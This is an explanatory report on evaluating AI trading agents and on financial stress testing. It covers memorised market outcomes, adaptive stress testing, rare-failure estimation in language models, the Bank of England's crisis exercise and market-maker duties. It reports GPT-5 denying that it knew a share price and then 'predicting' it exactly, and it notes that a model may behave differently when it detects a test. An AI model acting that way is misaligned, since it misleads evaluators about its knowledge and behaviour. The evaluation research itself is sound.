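| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 51% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 48% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46% | 45% | 32% |

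GPT-5's 39% accuracy in the later period is a better guide to its forecasting ability than its accuracy in the known period, which was more than twice as high. When told to assume it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "predicted" it to the cent.

Telling GPT-5 to assume an earlier date cut how often it claimed to know the answer from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The instruction did not change what it remembered. Removing the facts a model says it knows does not solve the problem either, because GPT-5 was still right 75% of the time on facts from the known period that it said it did not know.

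This kind of memory could make a stress test falsely reassuring. In a test that replays the March 2020 crash, an agent that remembers how quickly share prices recovered might buy as they fall and appear to steady the market. The same agent might sell in a new crisis, where it has no recovery to remember.

### Remedies for remembered outcomes

The simplest way to keep a model from relying on memory is to test it only on events after its knowledge ends. In tests by Qian and colleagues, models' knowledge generally ended by the dates their developers stated. GPT-5's ended on the stated date, and Llama's faded ten quarters earlier than stated. DeepSeek publishes no date, so an evaluator has to measure it by quizzing the model on dated facts. But people write far more about a famous crash than about an ordinary month's share price, so a model might remember the crash even if the quiz suggests its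 knowledge ended before then.

Testing a model only on crises that happened after its knowledge ended leaves very few to test on. The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 qualifies for GPT-5, but newer models' training data may cover it. A system that gets through a single crisis without failing could still have a failure rate of up to 95%, at 95% confidence, according to the formula behind the rule of three.

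Researchers have also trained models only on text written before a chosen date. Such models could be tested on a past crisis without knowing how it ended. But the ones Qian and colleagues tested were tiny by current standards and scored close to random guessing on facts from both before and after their cutoff dates, so they are too weak to show how a modern agent would behave.

Other remedies try to stop a model from using its memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites evidence that hiding identifying details does not reliably prevent recall, and offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent skill comes from memory. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) argues that making a model forget is impractical for backtests because each model would need separate treatment for every stock and date. It instead compares the model's output with and without the financial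 information supplied for a decision, to reduce the influence of what the model remembers.

Li and colleagues had an LLM write trading rules as computer code instead of making each trade itself. The code acted only on the data it received, and the researchers tested it on altered versions of historical data. On new data, their method earned risk-adjusted returns 1.4 times those of the best competing method. However, an LLM that has memorized a crash could still write rules that happen to suit that crash.

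Changing the outcome is a more direct check. An evaluator could give an agent two versions of March 2020 that are identical up to a certain day, after which prices recover in one and keep falling in the other. If the agent keeps buying in both, it may be relying on memory, or it may be following a fixed rule. Running the same test on an invented company would help distinguish these explanations.

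*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading agents and found that only 50 reported splitting their data consistently by time, a basic precaution. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) automatically fails any agent whose backtest uses information from after the permitted date. This check can find later data in the agent's files, but it may miss an outcome the model has memorized.

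### Recorded data cannot react

Even a perfect backtest is limited because recorded prices don't respond to the agent's trades, and no treatment of memory can change that. If an agent sells 300 shares during a replay of a crash, it receives the recorded price, and so would each of 400 copies doing the same. The replay would give every copy the same score as a single agent and miss the kind of crash that such a group caused in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

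The problem extends beyond trading. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any agent's actions can change its environment and create feedback loops. A fixed dataset can show that one agent misjudges a falling market or becomes overconfident during the fall. To find out whether many such agents would make the fall worse, an evaluator needs a test in which their actions affect the market.

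## Stress tests that search for failure or rehearse a crisis

A stress test deliberately subjects a system to severe conditions, real or simulated. Even in a simulator where prices respond to an agent's trades, someone has to choose which conditions to simulate. In aviation, engineers have used an algorithm to search for the conditions that make a system fail. The Bank of England has instead asked many financial firms how they would act in an imagined crisis, combined their answers, and asked them again.

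### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly. If a system fails once in a million runs, an evaluator needs about a million runs to see one failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that uses a learning algorithm to search for ways to make the system fail.

The method needs a simulator containing both the system and its surroundings. At each step, the learner chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft, and the simulator calculates what happens next. The learner then receives a score:

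- For each disturbance, it receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so rare disturbances cost more than common ones.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the distance from failure, such as how far apart two aircraft stayed.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is also the most likely one. In a hypothetical example, one failure needs three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1. Their combined probability is 0.001, which gives a score of −6.9. Another failure needs two disturbances with probabilities of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.001. Their combined probability is 0.00025, which gives a score of −8.3, so the learner selects the failure caused by three moderately unusual events.

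Without this preference, the search would return many useless results, because almost any system will fail under some sequence of events. Lee and colleagues give the example of an approaching car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment.

Their learner keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried. Among the disturbances already tried at a given point, it picks the one with the highest value of

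Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score of runs that used the disturbance, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the learner has tried the disturbance there, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for disturbances it has rarely tried, which stops the search from settling too early on the first weakness it finds.

The evaluator doesn't need access to the system's code. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the aircraft simulator is too complicated for the learner to control every part directly, so the learner chooses seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so engineers can replay a failure and study it. Replaying a failure may not work for an LLM agent that runs on a vendor's servers. In the fund-redemption game, copies of one DeepSeek model gave different answers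 to the same prompt even when randomness was kept to a minimum.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or level off. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, by running both in parallel and searching for encounters where only one failed.

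| Search | Encounters searched | Near-collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 encounters |

Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found no near-collisions in the same computing time. The learner was choosing the disturbances, so 18 in 100 is not a failure rate. In ordinary simulations of about six million encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision roughly once in 5,700.

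ACAS X was safer overall than TCAS, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions in the large simulations. It also warned pilots later, which reduced unnecessary alerts but sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. An evaluator could use the same method to look for conditions in which a market does worse with AI agents than without them.

The three-aircraft search also found a failure that tests with two aircraft could not have shown. The systems coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same instruction and kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search found real weaknesses.

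A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe or the search had missed a path to failure.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) applies a similar tree search to LLMs. It proposes questions, checks the model's answers against verified ones, and searches more in areas where the model has failed repeatedly or that have been explored little. This can find weaknesses in a model's knowledge, but testing a trading agent would also require searching over sequences of events, since the agent's earlier purchases affect what it can do later.

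### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works backward to what would cause it. The evaluator precisely defines the failure, such as a market maker withdrawing its offers, identifies the limit that would trigger it, and calculates which conditions would reach that limit.

Before the Flash Crash, for example, intermediaries in the E-mini futures market never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined. If other buyers needed ten minutes to arrive, selling that exceeded other purchases by more than 600 contracts a minute would exhaust the intermediaries' capacity before they arrived. On 6 May 2010 the mutual fund's program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute, enough to fill that capacity in just over two minutes if nobody else had bought.

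If an LLM agent has no written limit to work back from, the evaluator can increase the stress gradually until the agent fails. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) takes a related approach to groups of LLM agents, treating stress as a continuous variable instead of only measuring accuracy on a fixed set of hard cases. Varying more than one kind of stress is important because the high-frequency traders on Nasdaq steadied prices when one stock moved sharply, but not when several did at once.

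### Estimating a rare failure rate

Knowing what would cause a failure does not tell an evaluator how often to expect it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about searches that find a single failure. Importance sampling estimates the rate by deliberately testing dangerous conditions too often and then correcting for the excess. The estimate is

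(1/n) × the sum of p/q over all failures

where n is the number of tests, p is the probability of the tested conditions in real use, and q is their probability in the test.

Suppose one day in 1,000 is a stress day, and an agent fails on 20% of stress days and never on calm ones. It therefore fails on 0.02% of all days, and an evaluator who sampled days at random would wait an average of 5,000 days for one failure. If the evaluator instead makes each test day a stress day with a probability of one half, 1,000 test days should include about 500 stress days and 100 failures. Each failure is then counted as 0.002 of a failure (0.001/0.5), because the test made stress days 500 times more common than they really are. The 100 failures add up to 0.2, and dividing by the 1,000 test days gives the correct rate of 0.02%. Random sampling would need about 555,000 days to estimate the rate as precisely.

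The correction depends on knowing how often stress days occur. If they come once in 250 days instead of the assumed once in 1,000, the true failure rate is four times the estimate, and the test results would not reveal the error. An evaluator should therefore report the failure rate on stress days separately and show the overall rate for several assumptions about how common those days are.

The estimate can also be badly wrong if the test includes one cause of failure much less often than it really occurs. Suppose the agent also fails whenever an exchange sends prices late, which happens on one day in 2,000, but the test includes late prices on only one day in 100,000. The true failure rate is now 0.07%. In 99% of tests lasting 1,000 days, late prices never appear and the estimate stays near 0.02%. In nearly all the others, late prices appear once, that one failure is counted as 50, and the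 estimate jumps to about 5%.

### Rare failures in language models

Developers care about very rare failures because people use LLMs so often. Dorman and Gillman (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behavior nobody saw during development is likely to appear once a model is widely used. If users run a model a billion times a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run will happen about once a day.

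In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate such probabilities by altering a copy of the model so that it fails more often. They sample outputs from the copy and weight each one by how much less likely it was under the original model. This is difficult because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the differences in likelihood multiply. If the copy makes each token in a failing output 1.1 times as likely, it makes a failing output of 100 tokens about 14,000 times as likely. Their training method therefore limits how far the copy departs from the original.

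They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. One group consisted of events that depended on whether particular tokens appeared in the output. For the rarest events in that group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the resources used to train the copy.

The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value, so an estimate for a one-in-a-billion event could be as high as one in 63 million. That may be enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one. However, the models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and it is much easier to check whether a token appears than whether an agent has caused harm. An earlier method that Yang and colleagues cite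 measured harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

Other researchers avoid training a second model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers and use signals from inside it to choose which ones to continue, favoring those that seem likelier to end in failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks.

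Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and measure failures caused by randomness in the model's output. A crisis changes many agents' prompts at once, so those agents could fail together, like market makers that all leave a market at the same time. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the chance of simultaneous failures as well as the failure rate for one agent.

### The Bank of England's crisis rehearsal

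Most financial stress tests examine one firm at a time to see whether it could survive a given shock. For its first system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) instead recruited about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, to study how their responses would affect one another.

In the imagined crisis, geopolitical tensions suddenly worsened and markets fell for ten business days. The interest rate on UK government bonds rose by 1.15 percentage points, and a medium-sized hedge fund collapsed.

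In the first round, firms modeled their losses day by day and explained what they would do. The Bank of England added up their answers, scaled them to the whole market, and compared what firms expected of one another. It then discussed the results with the firms and changed the scenario to reflect their combined actions, with larger falls in corporate bond prices and tighter lending. In the second round, firms considered how they would respond to the revised scenario.

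| What firms expected or planned | What their combined answers showed |
|---|---|
| More than half of the fund managers counted on extra short-term loans from banks, secured on bonds | For over a third of those managers, every bank in the exercise would have refused at least one of their funds |
| Pension schemes, insurers, funds and banks planned to sell company bonds quickly | About £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer |
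| Members of clearing houses, which guarantee trades, forecast how much extra security they would have to provide | The typical forecast was nine times the clearing house's own figure |

Each fund's plan could look sound in a test of that fund alone, because the plan assumed that banks would lend. The banks had the money but worried about being repaid, so refusing to lend was a sensible way to manage their own risk. The shortage appeared only when the Bank of England compared the funds' answers with the banks' answers.

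In the company bond market, selling amplified the stress, and banks acting as market makers were willing to hold only about £4 billion of the bonds. Five banks accounted for 85% of that amount. Many pension schemes had agreed in advance which assets to sell and expected to keep selling even as prices fell. Potential buyers needed weeks or months to enter the market. After prices fell further in the second round, some insurers and pension schemes bought bonds, but about £2 billion of sell orders still had no buyer.

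When conditions worsened in the second round, most banks also expected to cut the quantity of company bonds they would hold by at least 20%. A few kept or increased theirs, so the total fell only slightly but depended on fewer banks. An evaluator who tracked only the total would have missed that change.

The government bond market only just coped. Sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to buy at the prices in the scenario, and another £0.5 billion of sales in the longest-dated bonds would have used up the rest. The result was also soon out of date, because the exercise used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash than they borrowed in the market for loans secured on government bonds. A year later they were large borrowers. The Bank of England estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut in banks' lending to them, could more than double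 sales of government bonds.

Later events partly supported this warning. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 found that hedge funds amplified moves in UK government bonds by cutting their borrowing after conflict broke out in the Middle East. However, lending against bonds continued to work, and markets absorbed the selling. That shock differed from the scenario, so it could not confirm the exercise's predictions in detail.

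The fund industry drew a more reassuring conclusion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Bank of England's System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Exercise (SWES) Tells Us* (2025) emphasizes that investment funds neither started the stress nor were its main drivers, but acknowledges that the findings depend on the scenario. Funds did pass on pressure that began elsewhere, selling about £7 billion of assets so that pension schemes could withdraw cash. A different shock might begin with investors leaving the funds.

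### Plans to test AI

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed in a letter that the committee published in April 2026. Andy Bruce reported for Reuters that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden wrote that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations, which would focus on herding. The effort includes Project Logos, a simulation with other central banks. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the work but said the Bank was dealing with the problem only "to some extent".

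The Bank of England could include AI in its next system-wide exercise but has not decided. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, cites a person familiar with the discussions who said that turmoil caused by AI was one option. The current exercise, described on the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page, began in December 2025 and concerns private markets, where companies raise money without selling shares or bonds to the public. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies but does not test how AI trading agents behave.

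The most definite plan concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable models). The test will examine how firms respond and restore services such as payments. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of firms expected these models' cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The authorities also planned a December exercise to rehearse coordinating during several AI-related incidents at once.

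The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 warns that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. The 2027 test should help show whether firms can restore services after an attack, and the simulations could show how agents herd. The Bank's reply to the committee was fair, since it had begun testing, but the test closest to the committee's concern, in which firms would run their own trading agents through a shared market crisis, is still only an option.

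### What the two designs can miss

Errors in a simulator can make a search overstate some failures and miss others. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a sudden maneuver toward another aircraft. The simulator probably made these maneuvers too likely, because it left out the early alerts that warn real pilots about nearby traffic. It also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always followed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could have missed failures caused by bad sensor data or by pilots not following instructions. Engineers can catch the first kind of error by reviewing the failures the search found, but not the second, because the missed failures aren't among them.

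A crisis rehearsal uses the judgment of people who know their firms, but it depends on a scenario that someone imagined. The Bank of England specified the price falls in both rounds and firms responded to them, whereas a simulated market calculates new prices from each firm's orders. The Bank also cautioned that managers in a real crisis might be less willing to buy than they had said.

Firms may not know how their own AI systems would act. In the exercise, experienced firms badly misjudged how much collateral clearing houses would demand, even though those demands follow established models. An LLM agent should be harder to predict, especially since few firms in the UK survey understood their vendors' AI systems in depth. A firm should therefore run its agent in the scenario and submit the orders the agent places, rather than a manager's forecast.

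A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so good results under either design may not predict how it will behave in a real crisis.

### A protocol that combines the two designs

An evaluator could combine the methods as follows, using trading agents as the example:

1. Define each failure before testing. For instance, the evaluator might count it as withdrawal if the agents' offers fall below 20% of their calm average for a full minute.
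2. Work backward from known limits on cash, positions and staff to find the conditions that would reach them.
3. Build a simulated market where orders move prices, and fill it with as many copies of the agent as customers are likely to use. Check that it reproduces records of calm days.
4. Let a learner search for the likeliest failures, using disturbances such as falling prices, late data, false headlines and the loss of another firm. Run each sequence with and without the agents.
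5. Estimate how often the agents fail under stress, and calculate the overall rate for several assumptions about how often stress occurs.
6. Give the most serious scenarios to several firms. Each firm runs its own agents and sends the orders to a regulator, which combines them, calculates new prices and returns those prices for another round.
7. Keep some scenarios secret for a final test, and repeat the whole process when a firm changes its model.

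The Bank of England's exercise had two main rounds and took more than a year from launch to final report. AI agents can respond in minutes, so a regulator could run many rounds, until the orders stopped changing or the market failed. If firms sent their orders only to the regulator, they could also keep their strategies hidden from competitors.

The evaluator should measure the three failures separately. The results in this table are invented.

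| Failure | Measure | Calm | Stress | Stress, with an automatic halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Lowest quantity the agents offer in any minute, as a share of their calm average | 90% | 15% | 0% |
| Herding | Largest share of agents making the same trade within one minute | 12% | 70% | 25% |
| Amplification | Deepest price fall with the agents, divided by the deepest fall without them | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

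An amplification figure below one means the agents make price falls smaller, as the agents here do in calm conditions. Under stress, they nearly double the fall. The evaluator should calculate the same ratio for how long the fall lasts, since agents can prolong a crisis without deepening it. For a service that doesn't trade, withdrawal could be measured by the share of requests it accepts, and amplification by the length of the disruption with and without the service.

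In this example, the halt stops the agents from deepening the fall but also removes all their offers. The evaluator can test whether the halt helps overall by repeating the stressed runs with fewer and fewer other buyers until the market does worse with the halt than without it.

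## What market-maker obligations achieve under stress

A stress test can show that a provider is likely to withdraw, but it gives the provider no reason to stay. Stock exchanges try to provide one by appointing designated market makers. Most of the evidence that this improves trading comes from ordinary days, and there is little from crises. In the best-documented crisis case, firms met their duty in a way that helped nobody.

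### The bargain

In *The role of designated market makers in the new trading landscape*, Benos and Wetherilt describe designated market making as a form of insurance. Traders pay a premium in good times, through the benefits the market maker receives, and in return have someone to trade with in bad times. The market maker expects to lose money in bad times and earn it back in good times.

Market makers must usually quote prices for a fixed part of the day, keep the gap between their buying and selling prices below a maximum, offer at least a minimum quantity, and avoid large jumps in price. Suppose a share is falling from £4.00 to £3.85 and prices move in steps of 5p. A market maker that has to avoid large jumps must buy some shares at £3.95 and some at £3.90 on the way down. This buying slows the fall and gives other buyers time to arrive. But if the company really is worth less, it only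 delays the correct price, and the market maker loses money on every share it bought.

In return for these obligations, a market maker might pay no trading fees, receive a regular payment, face few competitors with the same status, or see incoming orders early. In 2012, according to Benos and Wetherilt, designated market makers in the London Stock Exchange's main order-book market had to quote for 90% of the day. They had to keep making a market in a stock for at least three months after taking it on, and wait three months before returning to one they had left, so that they could not drop out for a crisis and come back afterward.

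### The New York Stock Exchange's rules

Each stock listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has one designated market maker. NYSE lists Citadel Securities, Virtu Americas and GTS Securities as the three firms in that role. Designated market makers replaced "specialists" in 2008. Specialists also acted as agents for public customers and had to stand aside when two public orders could trade with each other. According to a Securities and Exchange Commission notice, the new market makers had neither of these duties but had to quote for a minimum amount of time.

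The main duties below come from NYSE's *Rules of New York Stock Exchange LLC* and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Enhancements to Its Designated Market Maker Program* (2023). The enhancements would not have changed these duties, and the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2024) records that NYSE withdrew the proposal.

| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Quote continuously | A buying and a selling price at all times, for at least one round lot (usually 100 shares) |
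| Match the best price in the country | 10% of the trading day for stocks that trade at least a million shares a day, 15% for less active stocks, 25% for exchange-traded products |
| Stay near the best price otherwise | For large stocks, within 8% of it when entering a quote, during most of the day |
| Run the opening, reopening and closing auctions | Supply liquidity as needed |
| Maintain a fair and orderly market | Trade against temporary imbalances, "insofar as reasonably practicable" |

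The firms must also hold a minimum amount of capital. Their time at the best price is averaged across the buying and selling sides. A firm that matched the best selling price for 20% of the day and never matched the best buying price would still score 10%, even though sellers in a falling market need the buying side.

NYSE pays its designated market makers a rebate on each share that trades against their standing orders. NYSE's *Price List 2025* (2025) sets higher rates for firms that match the best price more often.

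| Time at the best price | Rebate per share, active stocks | Rebate per share, less active stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | $0.0015 | $0.0015 |
| At the minimum (10% or 15%) | $0.0027 | $0.0035 |
| 20% | $0.0031 | $0.0035 |
| 30% | $0.0034 | $0.0045 |
| 50% | $0.0035 | $0.0045 |

The rates for active stocks also depend on the quantity a firm offers. For stocks that trade less than 1.5 million shares a day, the exchange also pays $100 to $500 a month per stock and part of its revenue from selling price data. Most of the reward for active stocks comes from reaching the 10% minimum, since going from 10% to 50% adds only $0.0008 a share.

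NYSE checks compliance itself, under the SEC's supervision. It can discipline a firm, but the automatic penalty for missing the quoting minimum is a lower rebate, cut by 44% for an active stock. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) explains that one month's trading now determines the next month's rates, under a federal rule that exchanges had to follow from February 2026. A firm that stayed away during a crash would therefore keep its old rate until the month ended.

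### Stub quotes

Before the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a US market maker could satisfy a duty to quote continuously with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent. During the crash, firms that had posted stub quotes still met this duty even after the real buyers had left.

In November 2010, the SEC approved a ban on market-maker quotes far from the best price (Dolgopolov, 2013, *Providing Liquidity in a High-Frequency World*). According to an SEC notice, NYSE's version limits how far a quote may be from the best price and is designed to work with trading pauses. If the highest bid for a large stock is $100, the designated market maker must bid at least $92. If the highest bid then rises to about $101.70, a $92 bid is more than 9.5% below it, and the firm must enter a new one.

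The ban stops trades at absurd prices, but it may not make anyone buy in a crash. If a large stock suddenly fell from $100, the Limit Up-Limit Down safeguard would normally block trades below about $95 and then pause trading, so nobody could sell to the market maker at $92. The market maker's duty to quote near the best price lapses during the pause. In a slower fall, the market maker can keep canceling its bid and entering a lower one. Only the duty to match the best price for part of the day and the general duty to keep the market orderly would require more.

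Customers have difficulty enforcing the general duty. After the crash of October 1987, investors sued market makers on the Chicago Board Options Exchange who had allegedly refused to trade or had traded at grossly inflated prices. The exchange's rules required its market makers to help maintain a fair and orderly market. Dolgopolov reports that the courts rejected the claim. The appeals court considered one of the rules too vague for private lawsuits and left its enforcement to the exchange, though the court left some room for claims under more specific rules.

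Exchanges therefore find it difficult to decide how precisely to word a market maker's duty. A broad duty covers whatever a crisis turns out to need, but a firm can always argue that it did what was practicable. If the duty is precise, exchanges can easily check compliance, but firms can also easily comply without being useful.

### The European rules

In the European Union, a firm's trading activity triggers the duty, even if no one has appointed it as a market maker. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, covers firms that make markets by algorithm, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2016) sets out the details. Such a firm must sign an agreement with an exchange if it quotes both buying and selling prices there for at least half of trading hours, on at least half of the trading days in a month.

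Once a firm has signed a market-making agreement, it must quote both buy and sell prices for at least half of the trading hours every day. The quantities on the two sides may not differ by more than 50%, and the gap between the two prices may not exceed a maximum set by the exchange. The exchange must monitor compliance continuously, and the firm must label its quotes and keep records for the regulator. A firm that quotes less regularly needs no agreement, so the least dependable market makers can avoid these obligations.

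The regulation divides conditions into three levels. In normal conditions, an exchange may reward market makers. In stressed conditions, which the exchange defines by sharp short-term changes in price and volume, it must offer incentives to market makers in liquid shares, exchange-traded funds and certain related futures and options. Trading that restarts after a volatility pause always counts as stressed. In exceptional circumstances, market makers have no duty to provide liquidity.

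| Exceptional circumstance | Must the exchange announce it? |
|---|---|
| Extreme volatility that triggers safeguards for most of the instruments in a trading segment | Yes |
| War, industrial action, civil unrest or cyber sabotage | Yes |
| Disorderly trading, with evidence of system delays, multiple erroneous orders or insufficient capacity | Yes |
| The firm cannot manage its risk prudently because of a technical failure, problems with capital, margin or access to clearing, or a ban on short selling that prevents hedging | No |
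| For instruments other than shares, an official suspension of price-transparency duties | Yes |

The list is exhaustive, and it excludes scheduled news that might move prices. Other countries have adopted similar terms. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Temporary Suspension of Market Making Activity* (2019) leaves the list to each exchange but suggests including extreme volatility, disorderly trading and the market maker's own risk-management problems.

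### Evidence from ordinary days

Technical faults halted two US exchanges in the same week of July 2015, which let researchers compare the loss of designated market makers with the loss of voluntary liquidity providers. NYSE, which has designated market makers, stopped trading from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. on 8 July, while other exchanges continued to trade its stocks. The other exchange that halted relied on voluntary providers. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, found that liquidity fell across the whole market when the designated market makers were absent but did not change when the voluntary providers were.

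The second halt makes this more convincing than a study of NYSE alone, because it shows that losing an exchange does not always harm liquidity. But something about NYSE other than its market makers could still explain the difference.

The harm was also limited. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) found that total trading in NYSE-listed stocks stayed within its normal range, as other exchanges took over the business. It put the day's total at $87.3 billion, compared with a range of $65 billion to $126 billion in 2015. The gap between buying and selling prices, relative to the share price, increased most for small NYSE-listed stocks. Both halts were technical faults, so they show what designated market makers contribute when nobody is panicking.

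*Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2018) examines an NYSE rule that makes market makers' duties stricter when a stock's average volume falls below a million shares a day. A stock that trades 990,000 shares a day should be much like one that trades 1,010,000, so a sudden difference in liquidity at the threshold probably comes from the rule. The stocks with stricter duties had more shares on offer, narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and more accurate prices.

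But market makers are paid more below the same threshold. At the minimum quoting times in the 2025 price list, the rebate is $0.0035 a share just below a million shares a day and $0.0027 just above it. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the duty and the payment, and cannot show what would happen if an exchange imposed the duty without the payment.

Dolgopolov summarizes studies from other exchanges. Studies of Stockholm, Milan and Amsterdam found better trading conditions in stocks with designated market makers, whom the companies that issued the stocks could pay. When London moved from compulsory to voluntary market making and removed some of the market makers' information privileges, dealers did less to stabilize prices. In Paris, a study of the most actively traded stocks supported the exchange's policy of having no market makers for them, since such stocks already have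 plenty of willing traders.

Companies don't hire market makers at random. Studies cited by Dolgopolov found the arrangement particularly valuable around events such as share sales and buybacks, but a company may be making other changes then that attract traders, and some of the improvement could come from those. The Toronto records avoid this problem because they follow the same stocks from day to day. Designated market makers there took on much larger positions when voluntary ones were absent, which is good evidence that a duty changes what firms do, at least in a year without a crash.

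### Why someone has to pay

A market maker earns money only from the people who trade with it, but others benefit from its presence too. Liquidity attracts more traders, whose orders make the market more liquid still, and companies can raise money more cheaply when investors know they will be able to sell. Benos and Wetherilt argue that market makers supply less liquidity than would be best for everyone because they receive only part of this benefit.

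In a hypothetical example, a firm would lose $100 a day by quoting all day in a small company's stock, while traders and the company would gain $500. No firm would do this unpaid, but any payment between $100 and $500 would leave both sides better off. In a very active stock, other traders would supply the liquidity anyway, so paying a firm to quote may bring no gain. This would explain why the benefits appear mainly in smaller stocks.

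A payment that makes market making worthwhile on average may still be too small to keep a firm in the market on its worst day. Suppose the role earns a firm $200 a day for 249 days and costs it $40,000 on one crisis day each year, for a net gain of $9,800 a year. When the crisis comes, the firm can take the $40,000 loss and keep the role, or leave the market and lose the role. At a discount rate of 10%, the role is worth about $98,000, which is more than the loss, so in this case the firm stays.

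If competition cuts the daily income to $170, the role still earns $2,330 a year on average, so the firm would still sign the contract. But the role is now worth only about $23,000, and a firm that cares only about profit will give it up to avoid losing $40,000. On every calm day, an exchange would see the firm quote the same way in both cases.

Something like this may have happened in New York. Dolgopolov (2016) reports in *Regulating Merchants of Liquidity* that Goldman Sachs paid about $6.5 billion in 2000 for Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, one of the NYSE's largest specialist firms. In 2014 Goldman sold its NYSE market-making unit, which covered more than 600 securities, for around $30 million. The two prices are not directly comparable because the first was for an entire company, but the market-making position had clearly lost most of its value. An official committee that studied the Flash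 Crash concluded that competition between exchanges had removed much of the profit from registered market making, and with it the exchanges' ability to impose significant duties.

### Whether the duty binds in a crisis

If the exemption applies in the worst conditions, the duty to quote may protect traders only when they need it least. Even without an exemption, the timing requirements in all of these quoting rules would have allowed a firm to be absent for the whole Flash Crash, which lasted about 36 minutes.

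| Rule | Length of trading day | Absence the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| London in 2012, quoting for 90% of the day | 510 minutes | 51 minutes |
| EU, quoting for 50% of the day | 510 minutes | 255 minutes |
| NYSE, matching the best price for 10% of the day in active stocks | 390 minutes | 351 minutes |

In London, market makers could choose when to use their 51 minutes. NYSE's firms would still have to keep a quote in place, but for a large stock, that quote could be up to 8% away from the best price.

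Monthly averages weaken the incentive further. A firm that matches the best price 35% of the time on 20 days and stops quoting on the 21st still averages 33%, enough for NYSE's 30% rate. In months with very heavy trading, which are often turbulent, NYSE also halves the share of the exchange's liquidity that a firm must supply to earn the top rates in active stocks. A smaller share of a larger total is a reasonable requirement, but it gives the firm less reason to supply more liquidity when others leave. NYSE may also exclude days when a system fault lasts more than an hour. After the halt of July 2015 cut that day's volume by more than 40%, NYSE proposed changing its billing calculations so that market makers would not be penalized for a fault they had not caused, according to the SEC (2015).

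A defender of the duties can reply that most stress falls well short of the threshold for the European exemption. The volatility clause applies only when safeguards trigger for most of the instruments in a trading segment. High-frequency traders on Nasdaq began adding to price moves when as few as three stocks moved sharply together. The duty therefore still applies in a wide range of conditions in which voluntary firms may already be making things worse. An exchange also cannot extend a declaration of extreme volatility past the end of the day.

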